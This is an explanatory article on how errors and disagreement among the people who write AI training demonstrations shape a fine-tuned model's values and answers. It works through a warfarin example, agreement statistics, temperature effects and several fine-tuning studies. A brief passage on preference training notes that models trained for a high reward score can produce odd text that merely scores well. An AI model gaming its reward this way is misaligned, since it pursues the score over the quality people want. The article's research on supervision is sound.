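# How noise and disagreement in demonstration data shape the values an AI model learns

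## Demonstration data and why the people who write it differ

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn in stages. In pretraining, a developer trains a network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, but it doesn't reliably answer questions. Developers then teach it how to respond, partly with *demonstrations*, which are prompts paired with responses that the model learns to imitate.

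People write or choose many of these responses. They make mistakes, know different amounts about medicine or law, and sometimes reasonably disagree about what a good answer is. These differences all enter the training data. How much of them ends up in the trained model, and whether errors cancel or accumulate, depends a good deal on why people differed.

Below, an *annotator* is anyone who writes demonstrations, assigns labels or compares responses. An annotator who writes demonstrations is a *demonstrator*.

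### From a demonstration to a trained model

Hugging Face's *No Robots* is a public set of 10,000 demonstrations by skilled human writers. In one entry, the prompt sets up a chatbot called Bunny, which stutters and doubts its own answers, and a user asks who founded Coca-Cola. The demonstrator wrote, "D-don't quote me on this, but I- it might be John Pemberton." A model trained on this answer learns to imitate its fact, tone and degree of confidence together.

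Few demonstrations deal directly with opinions or morals. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 13,000 demonstration prompts and a team of about 40 contractors. When contractors wrote both the prompt and the response, half of the responses were 18 tokens or shorter. Of the training prompts that the team tagged by content, 8.6% asked for opinionated content and only 0.3% for a moral judgment. So a model trained on such data presumably picks up many of its values and opinions from answers to questions about other subjects.

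The training step is *supervised fine-tuning*. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, give the standard objective, which training minimises:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the demonstrated response, $D$ the dataset, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to that response. Since the model produces text one token at a time, minimising the negative logarithm means raising the probability of each of the demonstrator's tokens, given the prompt and the tokens before it.

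The formula contains no term for who wrote $y$, or for whether $y$ is right. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, criticise standard fine-tuning on this ground: it treats every annotator as equally reliable, so the model absorbs the errors of the unreliable ones. (Their experiments use category labels, not free text.)

*Preference training* usually follows. Annotators compare two or more responses to the same prompt and judge which is better. In the classic version, developers use these judgments to train a *reward model*, which scores responses, and then train the language model to write responses that score highly. Other methods train the language model directly on the comparisons. Training only for a high score can lead the model to produce odd text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model's probabilities move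 away from those it started with. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early form of this penalty. For InstructGPT, the starting point was the model already fine-tuned on demonstrations.

The demonstrations therefore also affect later training, because they set the starting point and the penalty keeps the model near it. Bhatia and colleagues tracked models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families through both stages. Fine-tuning generally established the models' values, and preference training rarely changed them much. The researchers attribute this mostly to standard preference datasets, where the preferred and rejected responses tend to express nearly the same values, so a model can learn little about values by comparing them.

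### Ten answers to one prompt

Suppose a company gives ten demonstrators the same prompt. A user writes that a friend with a mechanical heart valve plans to stop taking warfarin, a blood thinner, because she is tired of the regular blood tests. The user asks whether to try to talk her out of it. Stopping is dangerous because a clot can form on the valve and cause a stroke. The ten demonstrators respond as follows.

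| Demonstrators | What the response advises | Why it differs |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Yes. Explain the danger, keep pressing, and get her to her cardiologist this week. | Legitimate disagreement with 4 and 5 |
| 4, 5 | No. Tell her the danger once and plainly, then leave the decision to her. | Legitimate disagreement with 1, 2 and 3 |
| 6 | "Let her stop without seeing her cardiologist." The writer left out "don't". | Random error |
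| 7, 8, 9 | No need. A few months without the pills is unlikely to matter. | Systematic error: the company's guidelines asked for a reassuring tone, and all three took this as a reason to play down the risk |
| 10 | She could ask to switch to a newer blood thinner that needs no routine tests. | Gap in expertise: these drugs suit many patients, but not people with mechanical valves |

A *random error* such as number 6's doesn't push the data in a consistent direction. Another person probably wouldn't repeat it, and neither would the same person a week later. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. That figure comes from labelling, and some of the inconsistency may reflect borderline items rather than carelessness.

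A *systematic error* pushes many annotators the same way, usually because they share an influence, such as their instructions. OpenAI's team asked workers to put helpfulness to the user first when producing InstructGPT's training data, but asked the same kind of workers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Neither ordering is a mistake in itself, but one line in a guideline can skew a whole dataset. Xu and Jurgens list other pressures that shift answers, including fatigue, the order in which items appear, and picking whichever labels maximise pay.

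Demonstrator 10 is careful but wrong because of a *gap in expertise*. Such gaps can be very wide. In a dataset used by Ghiasvand and colleagues, 4,048 crowd workers marked Wikipedia comments as personal attacks or not, and their agreement with the reference label ranged from 0.09 to 1.00. Flipping a coin would give about 0.5, so ignorance alone doesn't explain a score of 0.09. A worker at that level has probably misread the instructions or labelled very few comments. Expertise gaps are a cause of error, while "random" and "systematic" describe its pattern, so the categories overlap. If the company hired ten people with no training in cardiology, number 10's mistake could recur across the dataset and become systematic.

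The remaining people, numbers 1 to 5, agree on the medicine but differ over how far a friend should push. This is *legitimate disagreement*, in which each answer is defensible. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) call it "human label variation", the field's term, and keep "annotation error" for labels that people assign for invalid reasons, such as sloppiness, misread instructions or a faulty interface.

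In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to invented mental-health prompts on eight five-point scales. Their ratings diverged even after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales, and interviews suggested that they had different priorities. One looked first for anything that could hurt the user. Another asked whether the response would lead the person to seek help, since a safe but cold reply may end the conversation. The third stressed cultural context and gave high marks for boundaries only when the chatbot said outright that it was an AI and not a professional. Ratings spread most on responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least on those about ADHD. With only three raters, it is hard to tell whether the differences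 reflect schools of thought or just these individuals, but the interviews make carelessness an unlikely explanation.

Comparisons of everyday responses show something similar with lower stakes. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two preference datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Annotators disagreed on about 39% of pairs in the first and 24% in the second. In samples of these disagreements, the researchers found differences over length in 38% and 44% of cases, prompts open to more than one reading in 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses in only 14% and 24%. A single case could have several causes. The researchers agreed only moderately on the causes, so the percentages are rough.

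*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) breaks down the variation in a set of labels for natural-language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Much of the disagreement came from consistent individual tendencies and from pairs of annotators who reliably sided with or against each other. This is evidence that the disagreement isn't just noise, but it doesn't show who is right, because an annotator who has misunderstood the task can also be consistent.

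### Values as stances

Whether stopping warfarin is dangerous is a question of fact. Whether to keep pressing a friend about it calls for a judgment, and Bhatia and colleagues define a model's *values* through questions of that kind. For a topic $T$, such as immigration, they put many questions to the model and classify each response as supporting, neutral or opposing. The model's value on the topic is the average probability of each stance:

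$$v_\theta(T) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\left[p(s \mid x, y, T)\right], \quad s \in \{\text{support, neutral, oppose}\}$$

The researchers used 550 questions on 11 topics and sampled five responses to each question. OpenAI's GPT-4o classified the responses, and when two of the researchers checked 100 of them by hand, they agreed with it 92% of the time. The definition covers only what a model writes, not anything like inner conviction.

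The same measure can be applied to a dataset. If the topic is "talking the friend out of it", demonstrators 1 to 3 support it, demonstrator 10 is roughly neutral, and the other six oppose it. Only two of those six oppose it out of respect for her right to decide. Three underrate the danger, and one left out a word by mistake. A model that imitated this dataset faithfully would appear to lean towards personal autonomy, mostly because of the demonstrators' mistakes.

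### Measuring agreement

The simplest statistic is *raw agreement*, the share of items on which two annotators give the same answer. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the annotators who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group did so 77.3% of the time. Both figures measure agreement on comparisons, not demonstrations.

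Raw agreement overstates annotators' reliability when one answer is much more common than the others. In *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data*, Hallgren (2012) gives the example of two raters who each label 10% of people as depressed at random and still agree 82% of the time.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. With $p_o$ for observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

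$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose two annotators each call 90% of responses safe, and agree on 84% of them. By chance both would say "safe" on $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ of items and both "unsafe" on $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$, so $p_e = 0.82$. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{0.84 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = \frac{0.02}{0.18} \approx 0.11$$

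The low figure is less surprising when we count the responses. Each annotator flags ten out of 100 as unsafe, but they have only two of these in common.

One weakness of kappa is that it drops when one answer dominates, even if raw agreement stays the same. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* shows this with two examiners who agreed on 53 of 60 eyes. Originally, 52 of the shared answers were "yes" and one was "no", and kappa was 0.18. Rebalancing the shared answers to 27 and 26 raised it to 0.77. Hallgren considers such low values unrepresentative, but that objection seems weaker for safety labels, because the purpose of labelling is to find the rare unsafe items.

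*Krippendorff's alpha* measures agreement between annotators. It is defined as $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. The measure, described in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011), works with any number of annotators, with missing data, and with ratings as well as categories. For ratings, small disagreements count less than large ones. In one of the paper's examples, two observers give the same yes-or-no answer on six of ten items, but alpha is only 0.095. A common rule of thumb is to treat data with an alpha below 0.67 as unreliable.

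The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) suits numerical ratings. It estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between the items rather than differences between raters or other error. By a common convention, values below 0.40 are poor and values of 0.75 or above are excellent. The three psychiatrists' pooled ICC was 0.269, so about 27% of the variation in their scores reflected real differences between the responses. ICCs on individual scales ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Averaging the three raters' scores raises the pooled ICC to 0.525, but Jafari and colleagues object that the average may not match any clinician's actual view.

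Alpha can also fall below zero, as it did (−0.203) for their scale on boundaries and disclaimers. They read this as systematic disagreement. In the raw scores, the strictest psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, while the most lenient gave 3s, 4s and 5s. The negative value comes largely from a fixed gap between two standards rather than from opposite rankings, since the strictest psychiatrist scored nearly every response the same. We can't tell from an agreement statistic alone whether such a gap is an error or a difference in values.

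### Labels, comparisons and free text

All these statistics need several people to answer the same item in a form that can be matched. A *label* is a choice from a fixed list, so two labels either match or they don't. A *comparison* is nearly as easy to match, but it only ranks the responses on offer, so an annotator who dislikes both can do little more than call a tie. A demonstration is free text, and demonstrators 1, 2 and 3 would not write the same sentences, so someone has to decide whether their responses give the same advice before counting how many agree.

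Cost also discourages companies from collecting several responses to the same prompt. Writing a careful response takes far longer than choosing between existing ones, so paying ten people to answer one prompt looks wasteful when they could answer ten different prompts instead. *What Comes Next?* (2023), a study of how human-written text varies, notes that datasets with several human responses to the same prompt are scarce. It also distinguishes variation in how one person could answer from variation between people, which such data can mix together.

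Research on annotators has therefore focused mostly on labels and, more recently, comparisons. Even there, the records are often incomplete. Xu and colleagues observe that major public preference datasets either use one annotator per item or release a single merged judgment, and that developers have almost stopped reporting who their annotators are. Results about labels apply to demonstrations only by analogy. The analogy is probably good for slips and gaps in knowledge, which occur in any task, but weaker for disagreements over tone, emphasis and what to leave out, which a fixed list of labels hardly captures.

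Each entry in No Robots has one conversation, a category and a prompt identifier, but no field for the writer. The "Who are the annotators?" section of the dataset's information page is still blank. If the warfarin prompt were in a dataset like this, a researcher would probably find only one of the ten answers, with no sign that the other nine were possible.

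## What fine-tuning learns from demonstrators who differ

Disagreement between demonstrators can affect a model even when the dataset keeps only one answer per prompt. Different demonstrators answer similar prompts about friends and drugs, and training fits a single set of parameters to all their answers. If 60% of demonstrators would keep pressing a friend and 40% would leave the decision to her, the answers across those prompts will show roughly the same split. How the split affects the model's responses depends first on the training objective and then on how the developer samples from the finished model.

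### Why the model learns the mixture

Suppose a company has $k$ demonstrators, and demonstrator $i$ would write response $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$. The company gives each prompt to one of them at random and pools the results. In the pooled data, the probability of seeing $y$ after $x$ is the average

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, use this set-up to study models that imitate many people at once. The fine-tuning loss is the cross-entropy between this mixture and the model, and it splits into two parts:

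$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[H(\bar f(\cdot \mid x))\right] + \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\bar f(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

The first part is the entropy of the mixture, which measures how much the demonstrators' responses vary. It depends only on the data, so training can't reduce it. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the mixture. It is never negative and is zero only when the model reproduces the mixture exactly, so the loss is lowest there.

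With the 60/40 split, a model that puts probability $q$ on the majority answer has a loss of $-0.6\ln q - 0.4\ln(1-q)$. The loss is lowest at $q = 0.6$, where it is 0.673. It rises to 0.693 at $q = 0.5$ and to 0.984 at $q = 0.9$, so training penalizes 90% confidence in the majority answer much more than an even split between the two answers.

A model that reproduces a mixture of answers gives each user one of them instead of a compromise. Once it has produced "Yes", it continues like the demonstrators who wrote "Yes". It would advise about 60 out of 100 users to press the friend and about 40 to leave her alone. In the ideal case, it gives a middle position only if some demonstrators wrote one.

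This result assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to fit any distribution, and random assignment of prompts. Without random assignment, demonstrator $i$'s weight on a given kind of prompt is the probability that $i$ answered it, instead of $1/k$. For example, someone who wrote half of the medical responses has half of the weight on medical questions, whatever their share of the whole dataset.

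### What sampling does to a 60/40 split

Developers often don't sample from the learned probabilities directly. They set a *temperature* $\tau$, which reshapes them:

$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, the formula squares each probability, so 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.36 and 0.16, and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives about 69/31. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into *greedy decoding*, in which the model always produces the most probable option, and a 60/40 split becomes 100/0.

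Whether this is good depends on why the demonstrators differed. In each row below, 40% of the demonstrators give one answer and 60% give something else. The last three columns show how often the model gives the 40%'s answer.

| Case | The 40% wrote | The 60% wrote | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered errors | The right answer | Six different mistakes, 10% each | 40% | 73% | 100% |
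| Shared error | The right answer | The same mistake | 40% | 31% | 0% |
| Minority value | One defensible view | Another defensible view | 40% | 31% | 0% |

When demonstrators make different errors, the model's most likely answer can be right even if most of them got the question wrong, because no single mistake is as common as the right answer. When most of them make the same error, that error becomes the most likely answer. The minority-value case gives the same numbers as the shared-error case, because the loss and the sampling rule don't distinguish mistakes from views. Lowering the temperature makes rare answers even rarer, whether they are mistakes, correct answers or minority views.

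The ten warfarin responses contain all of these. At a temperature of 0.5, the typing slip and the unsuitable drug each fall from 10% of outputs to about 4%, and the advice to respect her decision falls from 20% to 17%. The advice to press her and the dangerous reassurance each rise from 30% to 37.5%. These two are tied under greedy decoding, so with one more demonstrator misled by the guideline, greedy decoding would produce only the dangerous reassurance.

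These calculations treat each answer as a single choice, like a label. In free text, temperature acts on each token separately, which can reverse the result. Suppose the 60% who favour pressing the friend begin their responses in three different ways, each used by 20% of demonstrators, while the other 40% all begin with "No". Greedy decoding now starts with "No". At a temperature of 0.5, the minority's share rises to 57%, because $0.4^2 = 0.16$ is more than $3 \times 0.2^2 = 0.12$. A minority can therefore outweigh the majority if its wording is more uniform, an effect that results from labels don't capture.

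### When a model outperforms its demonstrators

If errors are scattered, a model can do better than everyone who wrote its training data. Zhang and colleagues call this *transcendence*. Let $R(f)$ be the average reward, or score, that responses drawn from $f$ receive on some set of test prompts. Transcendence means that the model $\hat f$ beats the best of its demonstrators:

$$R(\hat f) > \max_{i} R(f_i)$$

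At a temperature of 1 this can't happen in their set-up. The model reproduces the mixture, so its average reward is the mean of the demonstrators' average rewards, and a mean can't exceed its largest member. The researchers then proved that every sufficiently low temperature produces transcendence if, and only if, the greedy version of the model beats the best demonstrator. (Their proofs apply the temperature to probabilities instead of log-probabilities. This gives different numbers at 0.5 but the same limit near zero.)

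They also proved that the condition holds when a single demonstrator knows the right answer but responds at random a fixed share of the time, and when several demonstrators each know one area and respond at random outside it. Both proofs assume that the errors are spread evenly over all the possible answers.

The researchers trained small models, with 50 million parameters, to predict the next characters in records of chess games played on Lichess. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. These records are closer to demonstration data than the data in most research on annotators, because the models imitated whole games rather than labels. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model capped at 1500 didn't surpass the players whose games it was trained on.

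Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move for the weakest of these models. The gain was much larger in a few positions, which is consistent with the model making fewer occasional blunders. To explain the failure at 1500, the researchers suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player doesn't play like a 2000 player who does. In common positions, the moves in the 1500 dataset did vary less than those in the other two. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because most positions after the opening occur only once, so the researchers couldn't include them.

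Chess also has an agreed measure of success, but there is no such measure for deciding whether to keep pressing a friend. The claim that the model "beats the best demonstrator" on that question is meaningless until someone chooses a standard.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can surpass its sources. *Skill denoising* is the outvoting described above. *Skill selection* relies on people writing mostly about what they know. *Skill generalization* combines facts from different people to answer questions that none of them could answer alone.

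The researchers tested these routes by fine-tuning GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on simple sentences about invented people and places. The sentences came from simulated experts, so the researchers controlled what each one knew. In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and held a false belief about each of the rest. With 100 such experts, the model got more than 80% of the facts right under greedy decoding, but at a temperature of 1 its accuracy stayed close to a single expert's.

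Denoising depends on the experts making different errors, and Abreu and colleagues point out that non-experts often share their misconceptions. Selection can help in that case. For two experts $a$ and $b$, the researchers show that selection can work only if

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\right] > 0$$

Here $r_x(f_a)$ is expert $a$'s expected reward on prompt $x$, and $g(a \mid x)$ is the probability that $a$ wrote the response to it. In words, experts who are better on a topic must be more likely to write about it. In the experiments, training on responses from a large enough group of experts who kept closely to their own subjects produced an accurate model, even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts.

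This is a reason for a company collecting demonstrations to send the warfarin prompt to people who know cardiology rather than to ten more generalists, who could just repeat the same mistake. Neither option helps when nobody in the pool knows the answer, which is the difficulty with weak supervisors.

### Wrong targets in real fine-tuning

These results describe ideal training. Real datasets are finite, and a model can memorise individual wrong answers instead of averaging over similar prompts. Several 2026 experiments measure how much this matters by deliberately corrupting the training data.

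*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) covers GPT-2, the half-billion-parameter Qwen2 and the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. In three tasks, the researchers replaced 20%, 30% or 40% of the training targets with wrong ones, then tested each model on clean data with greedy decoding.

The first task was to label reviews as positive or negative. With 40% of the labels flipped, 60% are still right, so an ideal model that always chose the most likely label would lose no accuracy. In practice, Llama 2 fell from 94% accuracy to 85%, GPT-2 from 91% to 76%, and Qwen2 from 94% to 58%, where random guessing would score about 50%. Each review has only one possible wrong label, so the errors can't be spread across several. Memorising the wrong labels probably lowers accuracy further. The paper cites earlier research in which networks learned the clean pattern first and memorised the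 wrong labels later.

Translation from English to French gave a different result. The wrong targets were unrelated French sentences, so they didn't push the model in any common direction. At 40% corruption, Llama 2's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, fell only from 52.0 to 50.4, and Qwen2's from 44.8 to 42.7. GPT-2 lost more than half of its score, but it could barely translate to begin with. This free-text result fits the prediction that scattered errors do little harm.

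Question answering fits less well. The wrong answers were also drawn at random, but Llama 2's score fell from 86 to 52 at 30% corruption, then rose to 74 at 40%. More corruption shouldn't raise the score, so the individual figures are probably quite noisy.

Typing and grammar mistakes in the prompts had almost no effect in most of these tests. This makes sense, since the model learns to imitate the response and only has to understand the prompt.

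Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, tested the effect of error structure more directly. They fine-tuned Laya, a model that chooses between named options, such as departments to handle a support ticket, on 2,818 examples. In some runs they replaced labels with other options at random. In another run they replaced each label they changed with the option that models trained on clean labels were most likely to confuse with it, so questions about logging in were labelled as questions about passwords.

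| Wrong labels | Pattern | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Scattered | −0.2 |
| 20% | Scattered | −3.4 |
| 40% | Scattered | −8.7 |
| 20% | Towards one similar option | −7.4 |

At the same 20% error rate, errors in a shared direction lowered accuracy more than twice as much as scattered errors. Khan and Misri also estimated that the dataset with scattered errors gave the same accuracy as about 1,100 clean examples would have, and the dataset with shared errors the same as about 455.

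The model's confidence also fell as label errors increased. With clean labels, Laya gave its chosen option an average probability of about 93%. This fell to about 71% with 20% scattered errors and to about 54% with 40%, even though 78% of its choices were still right at the 40% level. The mixture derivation predicts roughly this pattern, because errors lower the top answer's probability but usually don't change which answer ranks first. Part of the drop may come from calibration, since the researchers also used corrupted labels to calibrate the probabilities.

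Each row in the table is a single training run. A language model wrote all the data, so the results don't measure human error. To see which pattern was more realistic, Khan and Misri had a second language model label the test items. In 16 of the 33 cases where it chose a different option, it chose the similar one. Natural errors may therefore fall somewhere between the two patterns.

The effect of errors in the data also depends on whether they fall where the model is already weak. *SIMIT* (2026), a paper on models that handle images and text, cites a theoretical result that errors unrelated to the input leave the best solution unchanged up to quite high error rates. But errors concentrated where the model already makes mistakes reinforce those mistakes as training continues. If a pretrained model already underrates the danger of stopping warfarin, the three reassuring demonstrators could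 do more harm than three people with unrelated misconceptions.

### Mixtures of opinion

In all of these experiments, one answer was right. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested opinions instead. They took multiple-choice survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They built 11 training sets from these questions, varying the share of examples that gave the first group's answer from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. They then fine-tuned three models of seven or eight billion parameters on each set and counted how often each model's answers matched each group's.

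On questions that the training data covered in different words, the models leaned further towards the larger group than the data did. If they had learned the mixture exactly, answers sampled at a temperature of 1 would have matched the proportions in the data. A leaning that is stronger in a trained model than in its training data is called *amplification*.

Greedy decoding would produce some amplification, and the researchers did record each model's most probable option. But the pattern remained when they used the full probabilities, and it appeared even on the training examples. The derivation doesn't predict this, possibly because it describes the lowest point of the loss, and a short training run on fewer than 200 questions, however often reworded, may stop somewhere else.

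On questions outside the training data, the models moved in the same direction but less far, and the effect levelled off once one group supplied more than about 70% of the answers. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, amplification mostly disappeared and the answers roughly followed the proportions in the data. The answers were numbered options, not free text, so the exact effect sizes may not carry over to demonstrations. Still, the proportions in the data seem to be a fair first approximation of the models' answers, and where the models depart from them, they mostly favour the majority.

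### Value shifts during fine-tuning

*Value Drifts*, the study by Bhatia and colleagues that measured values as stances, provides evidence from free text. The researchers fine-tuned four base models (Llama 3 with three and eight billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with four and eight billion) on each of two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, from which they used about 256,000 English examples. Alpaca contains about 52,000 tasks and answers that another OpenAI model generated from a small set written by people. Both datasets are meant to teach models to follow instructions, not to teach them opinions.

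The researchers put their 550 questions to the models repeatedly during training and calculated two quantities for each topic. *Drift magnitude* is the change in the average probability of a stance between the start and end of a training stage:

$$M_s = v_{\text{end}}(T)_s - v_{\text{start}}(T)_s$$

*Drift time* is the share of training steps the model needs to come close to the highest or lowest value the stance reaches.

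On immigration, training on WildChat raised the share of neutral responses from Llama 3's three-billion-parameter model by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Training on Alpaca raised the model's neutral share by only 0.01 and its supportive share by 0.15. On other topics too, models trained on WildChat were consistently more neutral, while those trained on Alpaca were more supportive.

The timing is approximate because the researchers saved the model only every 500 steps, and training on WildChat took about 6,000. A drift time of 0.09 means that the shift was essentially complete at about the first saved point, and it could have happened much earlier.

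The datasets themselves lean in the same directions. Bhatia and colleagues searched each one for examples similar to their test questions and classified the stance of each match. In WildChat, 72.3% of the matches were neutral, while in Alpaca, 67% were supportive. We would expect this from the mixture derivation, though the researchers compared only directions, not exact proportions.

"Neutral" also covers two different kinds of response. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% refused to take a position and 38% discussed the issue in a balanced way. The refusals mostly reflect the habits of GPT-3.5, which was in effect the only demonstrator for WildChat's responses, so its habit spread through the data as a shared error would. The study shows that free-text demonstrations can set a model's stances quickly and without anyone intending it. It doesn't show how a model combines demonstrations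 from many people, because people wrote very little of what these models imitated.

### How much preference training changes afterwards

Bhatia and colleagues then ran preference training on the fine-tuned models with three methods. *PPO* (proximal policy optimization), the classic method, uses a reward model and a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *DPO* (direct preference optimization) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, also measured against the starting model. *SimPO* (simple preference optimization) drops the comparison with the starting model and largely stops adjusting the model once the preferred response leads by a set margin.

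They describe the resulting changes in values as minimal, but their figures seem not to fully support this. After training on UltraFeedback, a widely used set of comparisons, the neutral share changed as follows.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

All nine changes are towards taking a side. With PPO and SimPO, nearly all of the lost neutrality became support, which rose on climate change by 0.20 and 0.27 respectively. With DPO, most of it became opposition on immigration and climate change. None of these shifts is as large as the 0.38 from fine-tuning on WildChat, but several are larger than the 0.15 rise in support from fine-tuning on Alpaca, which the researchers present as an effect worth explaining. A fairer summary is that ordinary preference data usually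 changed values less than fine-tuning did, but sometimes by a comparable amount.

To test whether a narrow *value gap* between preferred and rejected responses explains the smaller changes, the researchers had a Qwen model write two responses to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a value and one opposing it. They labeled every supportive response as preferred in one version of the data and every opposing response as preferred in the other.

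With this wide gap, DPO changed the three-billion-parameter Llama model a great deal. Support for immigration rose by 0.53 when the preferred responses supported it, and opposition rose by 0.46 when they opposed it. The corresponding increases on abortion were 0.84 and 0.90. An increase of 0.90 leaves little of the original stance, although the researchers argue that DPO only partly overcomes a stance set in fine-tuning. SimPO had smaller effects, raising support for immigration by 0.15.

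PPO barely changed the same model's stance on immigration in either version. The researchers attribute this to the penalty for leaving the starting point, and weakening the penalty did allow larger shifts. PPO wasn't always so inert, however. In another of their models, it raised opposition to progressive economic and social policies by 0.54. Values from fine-tuning therefore persist under some combinations of data, method and model, and there is no general rule that they must. (Training against a reward model can also enlarge a bias in the comparisons, which is a separate effect.)

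Liu and colleagues also found that whether a model keeps a leaning from its first demonstrations can depend on the later training method. They started with 11 versions of a Llama model whose agreement with Democrats, as opposed to Republicans, ranged from 0% to 99%. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on balanced demonstrations brought all of them close to an even split, but DPO on balanced preference data left them near where they had started. With DPO, the most one-sided versions returned to the middle only when a clear majority of the answers opposed their leaning.

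*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning with later reinforcement learning across four models. The reinforcement learning rewarded answers a program could check. Fine-tuning changed the models' behaviour more, especially on safety, factual accuracy and how well users could control them.

In an informal research update from 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the released models, which had gone through every training stage. The fine-tuned models and the released ones scored very similarly on tests of refusals, unsafe responses, cheating on a programming task and decisions in ethical dilemmas. The team had expected them to differ, and it cautions that the result may not hold for other model families or future Gemini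 models.

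## When demonstrators know less than the task requires

Low-temperature sampling can correct scattered mistakes by favoring the most common answer, as it did for the chess models. Mistakes that come from missing knowledge are usually less scattered, because people who lack the knowledge work from the same few facts. Several people with no training in cardiology would probably respond to the warfarin prompt by suggesting a newer blood thinner, as demonstrator 10 did. More care wouldn't help them, since the suggestion is reasonable given what they know.

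Such errors are also concentrated in the hardest prompts, so a dataset's overall accuracy can hide them. Suppose non-specialists answer 1,000 prompts about blood thinners, 50 of which involve mechanical valves. If they get the 950 ordinary prompts right and make the same mistake on 45 of the other 50, the dataset is 95.5% accurate. But only 10% of the valve demonstrations are right, and a model that learned to match them would never produce the right answer on those prompts under greedy decoding.

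That calculation assumes that the model learns only from the demonstrations. A large model's pretraining data probably also covered mechanical valves, so fine-tuning could teach the model either to answer medical questions correctly or to predict what a non-specialist would write. Both behaviours fit 955 of the demonstrations equally well, but predicting what a non-specialist would write fits the remaining 45 better.

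### Weak supervisors and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this problem experimentally in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The researchers, then at OpenAI, worried that future models would do work too complicated for people to check. They used a small language model in place of the people and a much larger one in place of the future model.

They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned the large model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could do. The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) compares the three scores:

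$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

The student is the large model trained on labels from the small model, its supervisor. The ceiling is a copy of the large model trained on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling 90% and the student 75%, the student has recovered half the gap, so the PGR is 0.5. The student nearly always beat its supervisor, which the researchers call *weak-to-strong generalisation*, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the task.

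| Task | What the small model supplied | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | A label from two options | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | The first move | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT responses people prefer | A choice between responses | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

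The last task is the closest to learning values, and it had the worst results.

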